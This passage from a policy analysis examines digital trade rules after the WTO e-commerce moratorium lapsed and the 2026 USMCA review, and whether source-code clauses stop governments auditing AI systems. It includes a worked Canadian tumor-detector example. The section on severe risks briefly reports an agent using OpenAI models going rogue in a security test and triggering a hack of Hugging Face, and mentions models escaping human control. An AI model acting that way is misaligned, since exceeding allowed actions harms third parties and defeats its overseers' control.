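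*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains how the talks broke down. The United States first sought a permanent ban, then offered to accept a renewal until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. India and South Africa, which had earlier insisted on letting the ban expire, had softened their position. A two-year renewal therefore seems to have been within reach, but the United States helped to prevent it by insisting on a longer one for the sake of predictability, which Cory also wanted. Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension in May. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the council again reached no decision on the matter in October.

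The lapse has had little practical effect so far. The promise was never enforceable through WTO dispute settlement, and Jose does not expect many governments to start charging duties soon, because data is hard to tax at a border. Companies have partial replacements. Since May 8, 2026, the United States and a group of other WTO members have promised not to charge one another such duties. Kanth lists 25 sponsors in September, including the European Union, Japan and Mexico but not Canada. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce would create a permanent ban among its members. Neither arrangement covers every market, so a company selling an AI service abroad now has to check which promises its customer's government has made.

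### The USMCA after its review

The USMCA's digital chapter, the model for Cory's regional agreement, remains binding, but its future is less certain. The treaty required the three governments to review it on July 1, 2026. At that review the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", as US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer put it in a statement carried by WTAQ, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The USMCA will expire in 2036 unless the three countries extend it, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*. Until they do, they will review it every year.

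ITIF warns that annual reviews will delay investment in industries that plan many years ahead. ITIF would use the reviews to improve the digital chapter by narrowing the exemption for government procurement, banning taxes aimed at large digital companies, and extending the chapter to AI and security. Greer complained in his statement of trade deficits and unspecified "shortcomings", but did not mention the digital rules.

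Relations among the three countries have since become more difficult. Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that by November the United States was charging 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Mexico has been negotiating separately with the United States, and in early December the two governments hoped to conclude an interim deal by December 14, according to Periódico Zócalo's *México y EU buscan acuerdo comercial interino antes del 14 de diciembre*. Baker Pineda (2026) argues in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?* that Mexico's concessions in return for lower tariffs could set the baseline for all of North America. Bilateral talks could therefore decide the future of the regional agreement that Cory treats as a model.

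### Trump's bilateral deals and Cory's new recommendations

The Trump administration has dealt with most digital barriers one country at a time, often while negotiating over tariffs. In *Written Testimony of Nigel Cory*, submitted to the House trade subcommittee in January, Cory (2026) credited the administration with "major wins". Canada had stopped collecting its digital services tax, and New Zealand had dropped a bill to create one. Indonesia had made commitments on personal data transfers and agreed to remove tariff categories for intangible digital products. South Korea had promised not to introduce new regulations for digital platforms.

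The testimony made six recommendations:

1. Treat access to foreign digital markets as part of innovation policy, and publish a scoreboard of each country's barriers.
2. Keep seeking enforceable digital trade rules, while offering partners finance and technical help and threatening trade penalties against discriminatory laws.
3. Build trusted arrangements for moving data among allies, including common safeguards on government access.
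4. Challenge restrictive proposals earlier, before they become law, and use existing enforcement tools consistently.
5. Lead a lasting extension of the WTO ban on digital duties.
6. Treat restrictive forms of AI sovereignty as protectionism, resist forced disclosure, and seek workable rules on AI training data and intellectual property.

The list still includes Cory's demand for enforceable rules, but it no longer names the CPTPP or DEPA as the way to get them. It also relies much more on pressure. In 2022 Cory wanted to reward countries that engaged with American proposals, and in 2026 he also wanted "escalating trade responses" against those that targeted American companies.

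His praise for bilateral deals does not flatly contradict the 2022 ranking. He had dismissed bilateral talks mainly because the most likely partners, such as Australia and Singapore, already agreed with the United States. The Trump administration also negotiated with countries whose policies it wanted to change, and the threat of tariffs gave those countries the incentive that a digital-only agreement lacks. This approach achieved more than IPEF did, measured by how quickly governments withdrew taxes and bills.

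The results look weaker by the other standard Cory set in 2022, whether a commitment would last. He told Congress of anecdotal reports that India, Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand were looking for ways to renege, and said Indonesia was already trying to backslide on its promises. He also accused the EU of violating its August 2025 joint statement with the United States by moving to extend its platform rules to cloud services. At the same hearing, Representative Carol Miller praised the new bilateral commitments against discrimination but complained that South Korea's legislature was still advancing bills aimed at American companies. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Four Key Moments* (2026) records her asking Cory what Congress should do about it. A country risks higher tariffs if it breaks such a promise, and may risk them even if it keeps the promise, because Washington could later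 want something else.

Some of these wins are also far from common rules. Pakistan, for example, exempted American companies from its digital services tax, but their competitors from other countries still face it. A binding ban on discrimination, agreed by many countries, would protect companies from all of them, which was the aim of Cory's original proposal.

Asian governments have continued to make regional agreements without the United States. On November 14, 2026, ASEAN countries signed a digital economy pact that CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026) calls the first region-wide agreement of its kind. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the pact had taken several years to negotiate and reflected members' different levels of readiness. ASEAN includes Indonesia and Vietnam, the two countries Cory had most wanted to draw closer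 to American rules through IPEF.

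## Do these agreements stop governments from regulating AI?

Cory's critics object most strongly to the source-code clause, which bars a government from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of sale. A regulator may need to inspect an AI system before people use it, and the critics say the clause prevents that.

### The critics' case

On July 22, 2026, three weeks after the United States declined to renew the USMCA, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, asked USTR to remove the source code clause from any revised agreement. In their letter (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026), they argue that the USMCA already prevents regulators from accessing source code unless they have an open investigation, so officials cannot screen AI systems for problems in advance. They consider this restriction much broader than companies need to protect themselves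 from theft.

They also fear that the clause will grow to cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told USTR in October 2025 that forced disclosure of code, algorithms, weights and training data threatens cross-border AI services, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen replies that independent auditors may need the weights to find security flaws, check a company's safety claims or detect discrimination in hiring and health care. In *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025), the group also objects to fixing AI rules in a treaty while legislatures are still debating them. The extension remains an industry request. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists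 a side letter on code and weights as a possible change, but ICPA found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text.

Emily Jones, who studies trade policy at Oxford, makes a wider argument in *Digital disruption* (2023) that new trade rules promote AI more than they govern it. The rules strongly protect code and data flows, but governments mostly promise only to cooperate on competition, workers' rights and the ethical use of AI. She attributes this partly to large technology companies having more money for lobbying and better access to negotiators than consumer groups or unions.

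She and seven co-authors then examined the source-code clause in a paper for the British government, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024). They report that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, so a panel might extend the term to algorithms, training data or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs use a system. They also doubt that the clause does much good, because the governments that force companies to hand over code have not signed treaties containing it.

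In Canada, the complaint extends to data centers. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, pointed out in Policy Options in May 2026 that the USMCA's ban on data localization lacks the CPTPP's public-policy exception. Quebec has cheap hydroelectric power that AI companies want. If the province supplied it only to data centers that met its data-governance rules, the US government could call that condition a disguised localization requirement.

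Developing countries also worry that a few foreign companies will control the data on which AI depends. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) make this case in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries. The paper does not represent the South Centre's position, and two of its three authors work for an American campaign group. Rangel, Vipra and Wallach note that WTO judges have read "restriction" to include anything with a limiting effect. On that reading, they argue, a company might even challenge a law that required it to share data with smaller rivals. This argument is weak because a duty to share data does not stop anyone from sending it abroad, although the US Chamber of Commerce has made a similar complaint about the EU's Data Act.

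Their evidence about American practice is stronger. The Trump administration's agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia require those countries to let data flow to the United States but don't require the United States to reciprocate. India accepted a broad source-code clause in its 2026 trade agreement with the EU. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* warns that the exceptions are mostly reactive and may leave Indian regulators unable to audit algorithms before something goes wrong.

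### Cory's reply

Cory answered Public Citizen in February 2022, in the same ITIF paper that ranked US options in Asia. He called the critics' regulatory concerns "unwarranted" and cited as proof Australia and New Zealand, which had led the way on digital trade agreements and still updated their privacy and cybersecurity laws. Australia had also made search engines block material that infringed copyright and made platforms pay for news. Cory thought some Australian proposals were misguided, including those on facial recognition and breaking encryption. These proposals support his argument because Australia's trade commitments had not stopped it from pursuing policies he disliked.

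CCIA (2025), an industry group, made a similar claim about North America. It told USTR that the USMCA's digital rules had proved flexible enough to accommodate changes in domestic law, and that other countries had since adopted many of those rules in their own agreements.

Cory's examples disprove the broad claim that these agreements stop governments from regulating technology companies. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about AI audits, because a government can make platforms pay for news without seeing any source code. Australia and New Zealand were also following the CPTPP, which has looser data rules than the USMCA and protects the source code of fewer programs. A list of laws that passed also doesn't show which laws officials weakened or never proposed because a trade lawyer objected.

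New Zealand is an awkward example for another reason. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's electronic commerce rules posed significant risks to Māori interests and that the treaty's exceptions did not protect those interests well enough. Jones and colleagues write that the concerns included biased assumptions in algorithms and training data. As a result, New Zealand kept the source-code clause out of its trade agreement with the United Kingdom, although its agreement with the EU has one. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, suggests that the omission probably makes little practical difference because New Zealand does not seem to demand code from companies.

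### How a trade agreement changed the EU's AI Act

The drafting of the EU's AI Act provides direct evidence of the kind of effect that Cory's examples cannot show. Luca Bertuzzi reported the episode for the news site Euractiv in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023), using internal European Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, had obtained through a freedom of information request. Irion had already criticized the clause in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021), a study for German consumer organizations, warning that it would restrict the EU's power to require audits of AI.

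The EU had recently signed a trade agreement with the United Kingdom that bars each side from demanding source code owned by the other side's companies. One exception allows a regulator to require code under laws that protect the public safety of users online, if the regulator guards against leaks. On April 9, 2021, the Commission's trade department asked the department drafting the AI Act to make the text consistent with this commitment.

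The draft gave independent auditors, who would certify some high-risk systems, "full" access to source code. Trade officials wanted to delete "full" and to state that auditors could see code only to assess whether a high-risk system complied with the Act. They also asked to remove "full" from the powers of market surveillance authorities, and to bind auditors and authorities to confidentiality. According to Euractiv's report, which Most Favoured Nation quotes, the Commission made all of these changes before it published its proposal later that month.

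A trade agreement therefore narrowed an AI law without a lawsuit, a panel or public debate. The EU had made the promise only to British companies, but the Act applies the same rules to all providers, so the new wording limited access to every provider's code.

However, the changes were modest. Auditors and authorities could still see source code when they needed it to assess a high-risk system, and a duty of confidentiality is a sensible safeguard in any case. The agreement also has not kept the EU from seeking further powers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reports that draft rules for enforcing the Act would let the Commission inspect the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models. This offers Canada and Mexico only limited reassurance, because the USMCA has no equivalent of the exception for online public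 safety.

### A worked example under the USMCA

Suppose Canada requires an American company to give a private auditor the source code of its tumor-detection software before selling the software in Canada, and the United States complains that this breaches USMCA Article 19.16.

The requirement is clearly a condition of sale. The article forbids governments to require access to code, no matter who receives it, so sending the code to an auditor instead of a ministry does not help Canada. Canada would have a better defense if a public hospital had put the requirement in its purchasing contract, since the digital chapter excludes government procurement. But Jones and colleagues warn that this exclusion may not extend far down a supply chain. If the hospital buys a scanner from one company, which licenses the AI from another, the AI developer may still be able to rely on the article.

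The article covers source code and any algorithm expressed in it. Whether it covers weights is less clear. A trained network arguably fits the treaty's definition of an algorithm, because it follows a defined sequence of steps when it turns a scan into a diagnosis. But developers usually store weights in a separate file of numbers, so it is hard to say that the source code expresses them. CCIA's request for explicit protection also suggests that the existing text does not clearly cover weights. Training data is even further from the ordinary meaning of source code, although Jones and colleagues think a panel could reasonably include it. If the article covers neither weights nor training data, Canada could demand both without breaching it and would need an exception only for the code.

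The article's exception lets a regulatory body obtain code for a "specific" investigation, inspection or examination. A private auditor is not a regulatory body, so Canada's rule, as written, does not qualify. Canada could fix this by having its health regulator receive the code and hire the auditor as a contractor, although the United States might object to that too.

The word "specific" is the bigger problem. Jones and colleagues say that American agreements permit access only case by case and leave no room for checks before sale, and Rahimian Bajgiran says that regulators can see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. The text is less restrictive than that. It lists inspections and examinations separately from enforcement actions, and neither term implies that anyone has broken the law. Canada could argue that its regulator is conducting a specific examination when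 it reviews one company's tumor detector. The United States would reply that a check every product must pass is a general requirement, and that calling it specific would make the word meaningless.

If that argument failed, Canada could turn to the general exceptions, which the USMCA takes from the WTO's agreement on services. They cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. Canada could easily show that a tumor detector affects health, but it would also have to show that it needed the source code. The United States could propose a less restrictive alternative, such as testing the software on thousands of scans with known diagnoses. Canada would then need evidence that such tests miss dangerous faults that an auditor could find in the code. It would also have to apply the same requirement to Canadian developers.

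Experts disagree about Canada's chances. Jones cites the trade lawyer Neha Mishra, who believes the exceptions in trade agreements leave enough room to regulate AI but expects tribunals to find it hard to tell legitimate rules from protectionist ones. Rangel and colleagues are much more pessimistic, and say governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions. That record should worry a government planning to rely on the exceptions, but it exaggerates the risk for a well-designed health rule because it leaves out laws that nobody challenged.

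### Testing an AI system without its code

Canada could avoid most of these problems by requiring the company only to let an auditor use the software. The auditor would submit scans through the API and compare the answers with confirmed diagnoses, and the company would not have to hand over any code.

Irion argued in 2021 that even this kind of test would breach the source-code clause the EU was then proposing at the WTO, because an API is itself made of code. Jones and colleagues share the concern and want treaties to exclude APIs explicitly. The argument is weak where the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs, since paying customers do the same without seeing the code. It is stronger where a law requires a company to disclose the interface's code.

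Interface tests cover only the cases an auditor thinks to try, so they may miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Jones and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public false confidence. An auditor with access to the weights and internal calculations can test a system more thoroughly. On the narrower reading of Article 19.16, Canada could require access to both.

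The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, goes further and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The USMCA would not prevent this at American companies, because Article 19.16 protects only software owned by someone from another treaty country. If the law also covered a Canadian developer, the problem of the private auditor would not arise, because the evaluators would be government officials. But if the developer had to admit them in order to sell in the United States, and they could read its source code, the US government would still have to explain how a permanent presence inside a company counts as a "specific" examination.

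The clause therefore restricts some countries more than others. Many leading AI developers are based in the United States, which can inspect them without regard to the USMCA. Canada and Mexico mostly import their AI, so they are more likely to need the exceptions.

### Severe risks from advanced AI

Cory says very little in his writing on trade about severe risks from advanced AI, such as models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. His 2022 reply to Public Citizen covered privacy, competition and online content. In 2026 he treated forced disclosure mainly as a trade barrier.

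This gap is significant because the accountability principle, his main alternative to local control, takes effect largely after something has gone wrong. A penalty is a reasonable response to a leak of patient records but a poor substitute for preventing a disaster. According to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent using its models had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face. A government worried about more serious incidents would want to examine a model before its release, when there may be no complaint to investigate.

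Severe risks are also a reason to limit disclosure, though Cory does not develop this argument. Anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each government or auditor that holds a copy gives thieves another target. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the model on the developer's premises. A treaty could encourage this by allowing access while restricting copies.

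### What would narrow the dispute

A panel ruling could settle what "specific" means, but none of the USMCA rulings that JETRO lists concerned the source-code clause. A case would require one government to adopt an audit law and another to challenge it. A government that expects to lose may never adopt such a law, so the uncertainty could last for years.

The three USMCA governments could act sooner by agreeing that a review of an individual product before sale is a specific examination, that contractors may conduct it for a regulator, and that testing through an API does not count as access to source code. This interpretation would preserve the ban on demanding code for commercial advantage. Rahimian Bajgiran wants a new exception to let labor and consumer regulators audit defined categories of AI systems on a regular schedule.

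Newer treaties have better wording. The digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine drops the word "specific" and allows a "designated conformity assessment body", as well as a regulator, to require code. Canada's audit rule would probably be allowed under that text if Canada formally designated the auditor. But the agreement does not define such a body, so Jones and colleagues would permit any assessment carried out by a regulator or on its behalf. They also want workers' representatives and consumer groups to be able to examine systems.

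Their first choice is to drop the clause and rely on trade-secret law, which WTO rules already require countries to have. A company could then sue anyone who misused its code, without having to persuade its own government to bring a case. They admit this protection would be only as good as the local courts. As a compromise, Irion suggests keeping the clause but limiting it to forced technology transfer for dishonest commercial purposes.

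Irion's version would still prohibit the practice that led American negotiators to write the clause. Cory might accept something close to it, since he told Congress in 2026 that forced disclosure could be justified where it was clearly necessary and proportionate. But he would make the regulating government prove that it needed the code. Under Irion's version, the complaining government would have to prove that the regulator had a dishonest purpose. That would be very hard if a country wanted the code for its own industry but called the demand a safety audit.
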